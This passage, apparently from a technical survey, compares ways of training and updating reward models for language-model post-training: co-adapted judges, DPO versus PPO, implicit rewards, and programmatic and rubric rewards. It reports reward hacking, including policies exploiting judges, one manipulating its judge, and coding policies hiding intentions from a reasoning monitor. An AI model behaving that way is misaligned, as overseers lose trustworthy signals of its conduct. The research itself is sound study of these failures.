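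Training on the program's verdicts alone was simpler and also avoided the collapse. It gave 57.55% on MATH500 and an average of 57.5% on five mathematics tests, compared with 58.0% for joint updates. Joint updates had the same half-point advantage with a 1B Llama policy. The trial is good evidence that updates can stop a policy from exploiting a reward model, but the developer hardly needed a reward model for these problems.

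### Treating the newer answer as the better one

For conversation, which has no answer key, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate labels from the policy's own progress, without human labeling, in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. They train an 8B Llama 3 policy against an 8B reward model, then have the old and new versions of the policy answer the same prompts. They label the new version's answer as the better one and train the reward model on these pairs, together with pairs labeled by the original reward model. The policy then trains against the updated reward model.

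The labels are right only if the policy improved, so the team added two safeguards. It saved the policy at several points and kept the version that won most often against the old policy, stopping altogether if no version won 60% of the time. It also discarded pairs in which the older answer scored much higher than the newer one. Both safeguards used the previous reward model to compare answers.

The fairest comparison for Mutual-Taught is with a policy also trained by iterative DPO, but with a fixed reward model. That policy trained on all the prompts, whereas Mutual-Taught used a third of them for the reward model instead.

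| Measure | Starting model | Fixed reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 23.1% | 47.2% | 54.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.6% | 34.7% | 38.4% |

The Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, and the updated reward model led to 19% longer answers on that test. The lead on AlpacaEval remains after correcting for length.

The reward model's average score on the original RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, where it improved by nine points, while its accuracy on chat and safety stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy was already stronger at reasoning, so its newer answers there were more reliably better than its older ones. If so, this source of labels works best where the policy least needs improvement. The benefit wasn't specific to one policy. A 7B Mistral model scored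 46.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained against the updated reward model, compared with 42.0% when trained against the original.

Ackermann and colleagues had less success with similar synthetic labels. They built their own version of an earlier method that uses such labels to retrain the reward model on the current policy's answers. In three of four tests, retraining produced a worse policy than leaving the reward model unchanged.

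### A stronger model that rewrites the criteria

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) applies the idea to a reward system made of written criteria. Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights stay fixed, scores each answer against the criteria. Every five training steps, a more capable model, GPT-5.4, reads a sample of the policy's recent answers with their scores and looks for faults in the scoring. It then proposes several revisions, which can reword a criterion, add a checklist or a penalty for a specific flaw, or change how the scores are combined. The system rescores the same answers with each revision and adopts a revision only if it corrects the fault without spoiling scores that were already sensible.

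In one writing run, for example, GPT-5.4 detected at step 25 that answers increasingly contained placeholders and specific-looking but unsupported details. It tightened three of the six criteria, which also slightly widened the spread of scores across all the sampled answers.

With fixed criteria, scores can bunch together as the policy changes. One experiment used a fixed method that writes its own criteria for each prompt to score answers from before and after 120 steps of training. If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, the policy has nothing to learn from that prompt. With checklist scoring, the share of such prompts rose from 19% to 53%.

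The main experiments used a 4B Qwen3 policy. The scores average the judgments of three other language models. The last column shows how often answers contained tricks from a list that the team wrote beforehand and hid from GPT-5.4.

| Training | Writing quality | Roleplay quality | Writing answers with listed tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% |
| Fixed general criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% |
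| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% |
| Criteria and scoring revised during training | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% |

The most informative test was to train a new policy from scratch with the final reward system from the main run. The new policy scored 56.3 on writing and only 60.6 on roleplay. If the system's advantage had come from better criteria, the final version should have done at least as well as the earlier ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward system has to be revised as the policy changes. Penalties aimed at the faults of a policy late in training may not distinguish between the answers of a policy early in training, much as a reward model can suit one policy and not another.

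Keeping up with the policy took fairly little extra time. Each revision took about four minutes, which added 6% to the length of an average training step, although the more complicated scoring added more. The team also tried weaker models in GPT-5.4's role, but these models often failed to produce a valid revision or proposed ones that the comparison rejected.

### What each source still depends on

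| Source of new information | Main cost | What must remain true as the policy grows |
|---|---|---|
| People | Continuous paid labeling | People can tell which of the policy's answers is better |
| A program | Reference answers for every problem | The task has answers that a program can check |
| A stronger model | Access to that model, and its computation | A model clearly stronger than the policy exists |
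| The policy's earlier versions | Generating answers and retraining | Each round of training really improves the policy |
| Old comparisons, reweighted | Retraining | The old data contain answers like the new ones |

The program is the only grader here whose task doesn't get harder as the policy improves, because it just compares the final answer with a reference. But it covers only tasks that have a reference answer, and it doesn't check the reasoning.

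Human labelers cost the most, but they are the only source in the table with direct access to what people want. They become less useful as a stronger policy's answers become harder to tell apart, though better labeling conditions, such as access to a search engine or a way to run code, can delay this.

A developer can use a stronger model to judge its policy's outputs, unless that policy is already the strongest model. GPT-5.4 can judge the outputs of a 4B policy, but NVIDIA had to build the reward model for its 550B policy from that policy's own checkpoint.

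The two cheapest sources of training data add the least new information. Reweighted comparisons contain only people's judgments of the starting policy's answers. Mutual-Taught treats newer answers as better, but this relies on the old reward model's scores, because the policy learned to raise those scores.

### When the judge and the policy drift together

If the reward model's updates depend on the policy, the policy's faults can affect the reward model. For example, if a reward model slightly overrates long answers, the policy learns to write longer ones. The updates treat the policy's newer answers as better than its older ones, so the reward model learns to value length even more, and the bias grows with each round. Checking the new policy with the old reward model won't reveal the problem, because the old reward model overrates long answers too, so both models will seem to be improving.

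In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge and policy trained together can settle on shared shortcuts without some outside reference. They regard this as the main risk of joint training. They also cite experiments in which a monitor read a coding policy's reasoning and the monitor's verdicts became part of the reward. Some policies kept exploiting the tests and learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning.

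Two of the survey's safeguards address drift directly. The first is to keep human preference data in the training mixture. The survey cites URPO, a method in which a single model both answers and judges, and whose results suggest that self-generated rewards alone often fail to produce a reliable judge. The second is to train the reward model adversarially on the answers the policy currently uses to exploit it. This can repair known weaknesses without new human labels at every step, but it still requires some way to identify which answers are exploits.

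The trials used milder precautions. Shi and colleagues started each retraining from the original reward model instead of the latest one. This prevented errors in the weights from accumulating directly, although errors in the labels still could. Li and colleagues allowed their system to reject every proposed revision, and removing that option lowered roleplay quality by 1.8 points.

The results are evidence against severe drift in these reward models, since outside judges preferred the policies trained with updates. But those judges were mostly language models, and in the experiments at Meta and Yale, the 8B policy that learned to manipulate its judge also fooled two other language models. Human comparisons of the current policy's answers, kept out of all training, would be a better check, but they would have to continue for as long as the updates do. Shi and colleagues ran only two rounds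 of updates and warn that their method may overoptimize if the rounds continue without limit.

Even with honest labels, each update may help less than the last. The survey describes experiments on iterated RLHF in which retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed overoptimization, but with smaller gains each round.

### The largest policies in these trials

| Trial | Largest policy | Updates to the judge | Who or what judged the result |
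|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 52B | About weekly | Crowdworkers |
| *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* | 6.9B | Two | An 8B reward model |
| Hong and colleagues | 1.5B | Every training step | Answer keys |
| Shi and colleagues | 8B | One before the last policy update | GPT-4 |
| Li and colleagues | 8B, mostly 4B | Considered every five steps | Three language models |

The only policy in these studies with more than 8 billion parameters is Anthropic's from 2022, and people supplied its labels. Every attempt to replace human labelers used either a policy small enough that some other judge was clearly more capable, or a task with known answers.

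The trials also provide little evidence about whether updates matter more as policies grow. Among the Pythia policies trained on summaries, reweighting added 11 points at 1B, 28 at 2.8B and 15 at 6.9B. These gains show no trend, and the largest policy used GRPO while the others used PPO. In EvoRS, training raised the roleplay score by 4.8 points for the 4B policy and 1.8 for the 8B policy. Gains also shrank with policy size in Hou and colleagues' experiment, which used a fixed reward model. Because the judge in EvoRS kept changing, an outdated judge may not fully explain the smaller gains, but two policies are too few to be sure.

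None of the four recent trials compared an updated reward model with a larger fixed one. In NVIDIA's experiments, moving from a 7B to a 72B reward model also made training more stable, without any updates during the run. To choose between the two approaches, a developer with a limited budget would need to test both on the same policy and at the same cost.

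## Direct preference optimization and the claim that it removes the bottleneck

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. If it works as well as RLHF, a developer no longer has to decide how large a reward model should be, keep its training stable or update it as the policy changes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and showed that the trained policy's own probabilities can serve as a score for any answer. The policy itself produces this score, called the implicit reward, so on this view the reward model is always as large as the policy.

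Another argument for skipping the reward model is that it adds no information about what people prefer, since it learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that passing those comparisons through a reward model can lose information but can't create any. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any either, because the same reward model scores them.

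The early results supported the claim. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and that it matched or beat existing methods at summarizing posts and answering single questions.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the objective of RLHF. For a prompt x, the policy π should write answers y that maximize the average of

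r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where r is the reward, π_ref is the starting policy and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes this average, introduced earlier, is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, use this formula to replace r in the objective. The average becomes

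β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* gives the highest value.

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up every answer a language model could write, which is impossible in practice. RLHF therefore approaches π* gradually, through reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of its best policy:

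r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, and both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

This is the loss used to train a reward model, with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) in place of the network's score. Minimizing it fits a reward to the comparisons, and the resulting policy is already the best one for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward has the same differences between answers to each prompt, so writing rewards this way loses no generality.

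### One pair with numbers

Suppose the starting policy generates each of two short answers 2% of the time, a labeler prefers one of them, and β is 0.1. Both implicit rewards start at zero, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.5. The table shows two policies that training might produce.

| | Starting policy | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 2% | 40% | 1% |
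| Probability of the rejected answer | 2% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Probability of all other answers | 96% | 59.6% | 98.99% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In outcome A, the chosen answer is 20 times as likely as it was before training, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30. The rejected answer is a fifth as likely, so its implicit reward is −0.16. The difference is 0.46, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(0.46) = 0.61 and the loss is −log 0.61 = 0.49.

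Outcome B has the same loss because the chosen answer is again 100 times as likely as the rejected one. But both answers are less likely than at the start, and about three percentage points of probability have moved to answers the labeler never saw. The loss does not depend on how good those answers are.

Training on a pair widens the gap between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, though both log probabilities can fall, as in outcome B. As in reward model training, pairs have less influence when the policy already orders them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

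### What DPO saves and what it still needs

DPO trains a single model and keeps a frozen copy of the starting policy. By the earlier estimate, this takes about 3.15 TB for a 175B policy. That is half the memory of PPO with a reward model and value model of the same size, but only a tenth less than GRPO with a 175B reward model. The larger saving over GRPO is in computation, because the policy doesn't generate new answers during training and no judge has to score them.

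DPO still needs preference labels, and mistakes in them now affect the policy directly. Its basic form, offline DPO, also uses a fixed set of answers. Rafailov and colleagues recommend comparing answers from the starting policy, but developers often reuse public datasets of answers from other models. When the model that wrote the answers isn't available, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, which reduces the mismatch between that model and the data. Even a dataset that matches the starting policy perfectly becomes outdated as training changes the policy.

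### Overoptimization without a reward model

In a 2024 follow-up, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a policy can be trained too far with these methods. They had no proxy reward to track, so they measured the KL distance and had GPT-4 compare the policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries in the dataset. They trained Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods that apply other loss functions to the same difference in implicit rewards between two answers. IPO aims for a fixed difference, and SLiC stops increasing the difference once it is large enough. They ran each method with seven values of β.

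With all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL distance and then fell. With weak penalties, the 6.9B policies mostly reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the training data and then got worse. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance, also fit these results when the win rate replaced the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL distance. A quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

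Larger models overoptimized less. Under the same penalties, the 1B policy moved much further from its starting point and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. An answer's length alone explained much more of the variation in its implicit reward for the 1B policy than for the two larger ones, and more at small KL distances for every size. Adding a penalty on length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

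These results partly favor DPO. A developer who trains a larger policy automatically gets a larger implicit reward model, and in these runs that reduced overoptimization, much as larger reward models did for Gao and colleagues. But the largest policy had only 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was a much more capable judge than any of the policies. Developers also had no convenient way to decide when to stop training, because within each model size, the implicit reward's accuracy on test pairs had no clear relation to the win rate.

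These methods have no separate reward model, so the decline can't come from exploiting one. Rafailov and his co-authors attribute it to the comparisons, which cover so few of the answers a model could write that many different policies fit them equally well. Some of those policies often write answers nobody has judged, as in outcome B above. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

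Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that, in an idealized setting, every policy RLHF can produce from a set of comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, including policies that exploit a flaw in the reward model. DPO can also produce policies that RLHF can't. Suppose the starting policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only comparison prefers A to B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss, because it never writes B. RLHF can't reach that policy because its optimum scales each response's starting probability, and C's is zero.

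A real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the barrier is less strict in practice. But in a small test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated some answers it had not been trained on, but PPO's KL penalty kept those answers rare. PPO applies that penalty to whatever the policy generates, while DPO computes its loss only on the answers in the dataset.

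A falling probability for the chosen answers is not always a bad sign. The starting policy was often trained on those answers, so almost any change to it makes them less likely on average. In the 2024 experiments, win rates improved at first as that probability fell, and dropped only after it had fallen too far.

### Direct comparisons with PPO

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on real tasks. For safety, they started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on general instructions and used a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and safety. They scored the results, including for helpfulness, with public models that were not used in the training.

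| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers, then four rounds of DPO on new answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Much of DPO's shortfall in safety came from the mismatch between the policy and the dataset. Fine-tuning the policy on answers like those in the dataset helped, and training it in rounds on comparisons of its own new answers eliminated the shortfall. But a learned reward model had to label those answers, and the policy remained much less helpful than the one trained with PPO.

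The difference was larger on programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts before this training, 44.4% after PPO and 34.2% after DPO on its own attempts. Both methods learned from test suites instead of a reward model, so an inaccurate reward model can't explain the result. On a harder set of competition problems, the starting model solved 15.2%, and PPO raised that to 22.4%. After offline DPO, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved none of the problems.

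PPO's effect on the introductory problems also improved with policy size, from a loss of 0.6 points at 7B to gains of 2.7 at 13B and 5.8 at 34B. With rewards this reliable, larger policies benefited more from reinforcement learning, whereas Hou and colleagues had found that they benefited less when the rewards came from trained reward models.

Defenders of DPO can point to how much work PPO required. With a standard set-up and small batches, PPO reduced the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues reached 44.4% only after normalizing the training signal, using much larger batches and gradually updating the reference model toward the policy. A team without the time or expertise for these changes could easily get a better policy from DPO.

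The difference was smaller in comparisons on a broader range of tasks. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with both methods on each of five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO with all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). The choice of data had a much larger effect, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

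With PPO, Ivison and colleagues could also use a reward model larger than the policy. The table compares reward models of two sizes, both trained on the same dataset as the DPO model that scored 61.0.

| Reward model | Gain from best-of-16 sampling | School mathematics after PPO | Average score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 5.8 points | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 70B | 10.3 points | 58.0% | 62.8 |

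The 70B reward model selected much better answers, but training on its scores improved the average by only 0.6 points, with most of the gain in mathematics. Training helped more when the prompts came from the same mathematics dataset as the test, improving the policy from 46% to 62%. These prompts needed no preference labels because the reward model scored the policy's answers. But adding more mathematics and coding prompts to the general mixture did not improve the average.

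An implicit reward can't be made larger than its policy in this way. Being exactly as large as the policy guards against a reward model that is too small, but it also rules out the arrangement NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano, where the reward model was about eight times the policy's size. The pattern was similar when Ivison and colleagues started from an 8B Llama 3 model, with average scores of 64.1 for DPO, 64.9 for PPO with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. (A sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead of PPO here, but its table shows the reverse.)

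### Why implicit rewards judge new answers less well

A developer could try to keep offline DPO's simplicity while updating the data, by using the implicit reward to pick the better of the policy's new answers. This would require no other judge, but the implicit reward would have to be accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) compared implicit rewards with ordinary scalar reward models, using the same 2B and 7B base language models and the same preference pairs for training. On test pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the scalar reward model more accurate in 52% of head-to-head comparisons. On other datasets, the scalar reward model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and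 7% at most.

That difference affected the trained policies. The team trained a 2B Gemma policy with DPO, then trained it for two more rounds on new answers it wrote. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after the initial DPO. Labeling the new answers with the policy's own implicit reward raised that by 1.0 point to 11.1%, while labeling them with a separately trained scalar reward model raised it by 3.8 points to 13.9%.

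The difference is surprising because both kinds of reward model can use the same network, data and loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, so the added difficulty of writing them doesn't explain the difference. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of an answer's probability to its starting probability, so it can rank a correct answer first while that answer stays extremely rare. With a β of 0.1, correct answers need to become at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to gain a reward lead of 1. A policy that originally solved a problem once in a billion attempts might then still solve it only once in 45,000.

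The team tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A 1B model trained with DPO distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a scalar reward model. But the DPO model never produced a correct route when asked to write one. The result supports using the implicit reward as a judge, but it also shows that a policy can fit its comparisons almost perfectly and still fail completely at the task.

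Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to how each score is computed. A scalar reward model scores an answer from the network's internal state after processing the whole answer, and that state tends to reflect meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log probabilities of individual tokens. If training raises the probability that an answer begins with "Yes", the probability of "Certainly" may fall, because the probabilities of all possible first words must add up to one. An answer with the same meaning can therefore lose reward. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed internal states, they prove that an implicit reward never does better than guessing on tokens absent from its training data.

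In a controlled test, scalar and implicit reward models were trained to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were about 2% accurate, meaning they almost always preferred disagreement.

Real datasets contain more varied wording, so the effect was less extreme. After training on general conversation, scalar reward models built on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were usually more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards on paraphrased or translated answers. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or programming, so they aren't worse on every kind of unfamiliar answer. Scalar reward models also gave larger score differences relative to the overall spread of their scores,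 which should make reinforcement learning faster, according to the theory of reward variance described earlier.

### How a reward model can help without adding information

Better judgment of new answers doesn't explain why RLHF should beat DPO when both learn from the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same best policy if optimization is exact and the reward model and policy can represent the same reward functions. They then test whether the methods also perform equally well in practice.

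The experiment compared offline and online DPO, using Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same model and trained on the same human comparisons. Both methods used the DPO loss, so differences between PPO and DPO couldn't affect the result. Offline DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst as a pair.

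Online training beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes, as judged by GPT-4o, with no additional human labels and the same number of training steps. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, so the reward model had learned something from the comparisons that the policy had not.

The team tested several explanations for the advantage. It didn't come simply from having more examples, because nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly improved online training. It also didn't depend on varied comparisons, because an online round still improved the DPO policy when all the original summaries came from one model. Both methods used the same form of KL penalty, so regularization alone couldn't explain the difference.

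Swamy and colleagues favor the generation-verification gap as an explanation. Networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so when judging a response is simpler than writing one, the comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. RLHF learns the reward model first and then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward model, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

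If so, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. In a test with two-word summaries, online training gained about one point at most. A second test replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. Judging by this score requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this second test.

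Razin and colleagues' account may also fit these two results. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a reward that depends heavily on individual tokens would lose little accuracy on either task. Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian cycle experiment is also evidence against the idea that a hard writing task makes an implicit reward inaccurate. It doesn't rule out Swamy and colleagues' broader claim, which also covers how well the policy writes, because the policy in that experiment wrote no correct routes.

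In the summarization experiments with best-of-N sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one gave no clear improvement. The advantage of a separate reward model therefore didn't come from size, and a small one may be enough for this task. In Ivison and colleagues' broader tests, however, increasing the reward model from 13B to 70B nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16. Swamy and colleagues expect a separate reward model to help even more on long tasks that require planning, but they did not test such tasks.

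### How the judge returns

Many developers who use DPO still train a reward model. Meta did so for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. In each round of post-training, Meta used the reward model to pick the best of several answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers. It then applied DPO to human comparisons, mainly recent ones collected with the best models from earlier rounds, which kept the compared answers close to the policy's current ones.

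Llama 3 also provides the best evidence for DPO at scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tried both PPO and DPO, and that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. This is a developer's account of its own system, with the same limits as other production reports, but the policy was far larger than any in the controlled comparisons. The result supports using DPO to train the policy, but not the claim that a developer can do without a reward model.

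Online DPO depends on a judge more directly, because the policy keeps generating new pairs that need labels. People can label them, but only at the cost and pace of weekly labeling. Otherwise a reward model has to label them, and its size matters again. In the online DPO story-writing runs described earlier, larger answer-only judges led to better policies, and some policies overoptimized against their judges.

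### Which problems DPO avoids

| Reason a reward model falls behind | Offline DPO | Online DPO with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and instability | Mostly avoided | No value model, but the policy must write new answers and a judge must compare them |
| Outdated training answers | Moved to the policy's own training data | Fresh pairs for the policy, but the reward model's data can still become outdated |
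| Lack of ability | Moved to whoever labels the pairs, and limited by the policy's own ability | Depends on the reward model and its labels |

Offline DPO mainly avoids the problem that led OpenAI to use a 6B reward model for InstructGPT. A developer with a fixed budget and a good dataset can train a very large policy without paying for a reward model or risking an unstable value model. This advantage is considerable because, in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, better data improved the policy more than switching from DPO to PPO did.

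Outdated answers may become a greater problem as policies improve. If a strong policy already writes better answers than both answers in a pair, learning which of the two is better may do little to improve its own. It can still learn something from older answers. Ivison and colleagues' 13B policy improved from 56.8 to 61.0 after DPO on a public dataset of other models' answers. But to learn which of its own best answers is better, a policy needs new comparisons, and so a judge that can tell those answers apart.

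Someone or something still has to recognize the better answer from a developer's strongest policy, whether the label is used to train a reward model or goes straight into the DPO loss. The implicit reward does not become that judge just by growing with the policy. It draws on the policy's knowledge, but it is trained on the same labels and, unlike a generative reward model, can't reason about an answer before scoring it.

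## Programmatic checks, rubrics and self-judgement in place of a trained reward model

When a mathematics problem has a known result or a programming exercise comes with tests, developers can use a short program to reward answers that match the result or pass the tests, without collecting preferences. When a program can't check the answer, they increasingly write a rubric of what a good answer should contain and have a language model grade against it. Some of the largest policies grade their own answers this way.

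### Why a sound check keeps working

Comparing a final answer with a known one gets no harder as the policy improves, and the result of a program that does this doesn't depend on whether the answer resembles anything in a training set. If the check is sound, a verifiable reward therefore avoids the errors a trained reward model can make because it lacks the ability to judge an answer or was trained on outdated ones.

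Random errors in the check do little harm. Suppose a program accepts every right answer and a random 2% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 30% of the time, 4.5% of the rewarded answers are wrong, and this falls to 0.1% when the policy is right 95% of the time. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to exploit them. If a test suite never tries an empty list, code that crashes on empty lists passes every time. A policy can also learn to write code that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

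Rejecting good answers is usually less harmful than accepting bad ones, because it gives the policy nothing to exploit. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the checking program rejected many correct solutions, but training on its output alone worked almost as well as their full method.

As the policy improves, the problems stop being useful before the check does. GRPO learns from a prompt only if some answers score higher than others. If all the problems are equally hard and the policy writes 16 answers to each, a policy that is right 30% of the time gets mixed results on 99.7% of prompts. At 97%, all 16 answers are right on 61% of prompts, and the policy learns nothing from them. For this reason, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, selected problems of moderate difficulty for its 2025 model Kimi K2. A stronger policy needs harder problems with known answers, but the hardest problems may have no known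 answer.

### Where DeepSeek-R1 still needed reward models

DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

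The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to its starting point. Letting the policy move away from that point would be risky with a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers, but not with a program that only compares results.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning, either for final answers or for individual steps, because it had observed policies exploiting such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also take substantial computing resources and complicate training. DeepSeek does not argue that a neural network would be unable to judge mathematics.

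R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, and its reward did not account for either problem. For R1, DeepSeek added a programmatic reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. It used trained reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The helpfulness reward model had R1's architecture plus an output layer for the score, which made it as large as the policy. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer marked safe or unsafe.

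DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. The reward model was therefore unsafe to optimize against for long, even though it matched the policy's size. The problem may have been the labels rather than the size, since another language model produced them and there were far fewer than Meta collected for Llama 2.

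### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt and gives each a weight. Undesirable features have negative weights. A judge model decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula combines the verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

reward = (weights of desired features present + weights of undesired features absent) / sum of all weights,

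ignoring minus signs. The table shows an invented rubric for the question "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache while I'm on warfarin?"

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | No | Yes |
| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives false information about either drug | −2 | No | Yes |
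| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

Each verdict is a narrow yes-or-no decision, which should be easier than judging an answer's overall quality. The rubric can also supply facts that the judge doesn't know. But someone has to choose the criteria and weights well. Answer B wins here despite its false statement because the penalty for it is smaller than the reward for one piece of standard advice.

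### The policy as its own judge

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, using programmatic rewards for mathematics, logic and code, and a mixture of programs and language-model judges for instruction following. It still used one specialized reward model, a separately trained judge, to detect factual claims that the context didn't support.

For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, K2 judged its own answers by comparing them in pairs. It used general rubrics for the assistant's values, rubrics aimed at known forms of reward hacking, and rubrics that human annotators wrote for specific instructions. Human preferences still played a part, because Moonshot had first used preference datasets to train K2 as a judge. During reinforcement learning, the company kept training the judge on the policy's latest answers to problems with programmatic checks. It expected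 this training to improve the judge's more subjective verdicts too.

DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* and used reinforcement learning to train one network both to answer and to judge, on tasks that come with rubrics. It says the scores are highly robust because the judge can use the policy's full reasoning ability, and that the method needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations, but it gives no figures for these claims. DeepSeek used the method to train specialist models, and the final model then learned from the specialists' token probabilities. That stage needs no reward, but the final model can pick up any bad behavior that a specialist's judge encouraged.

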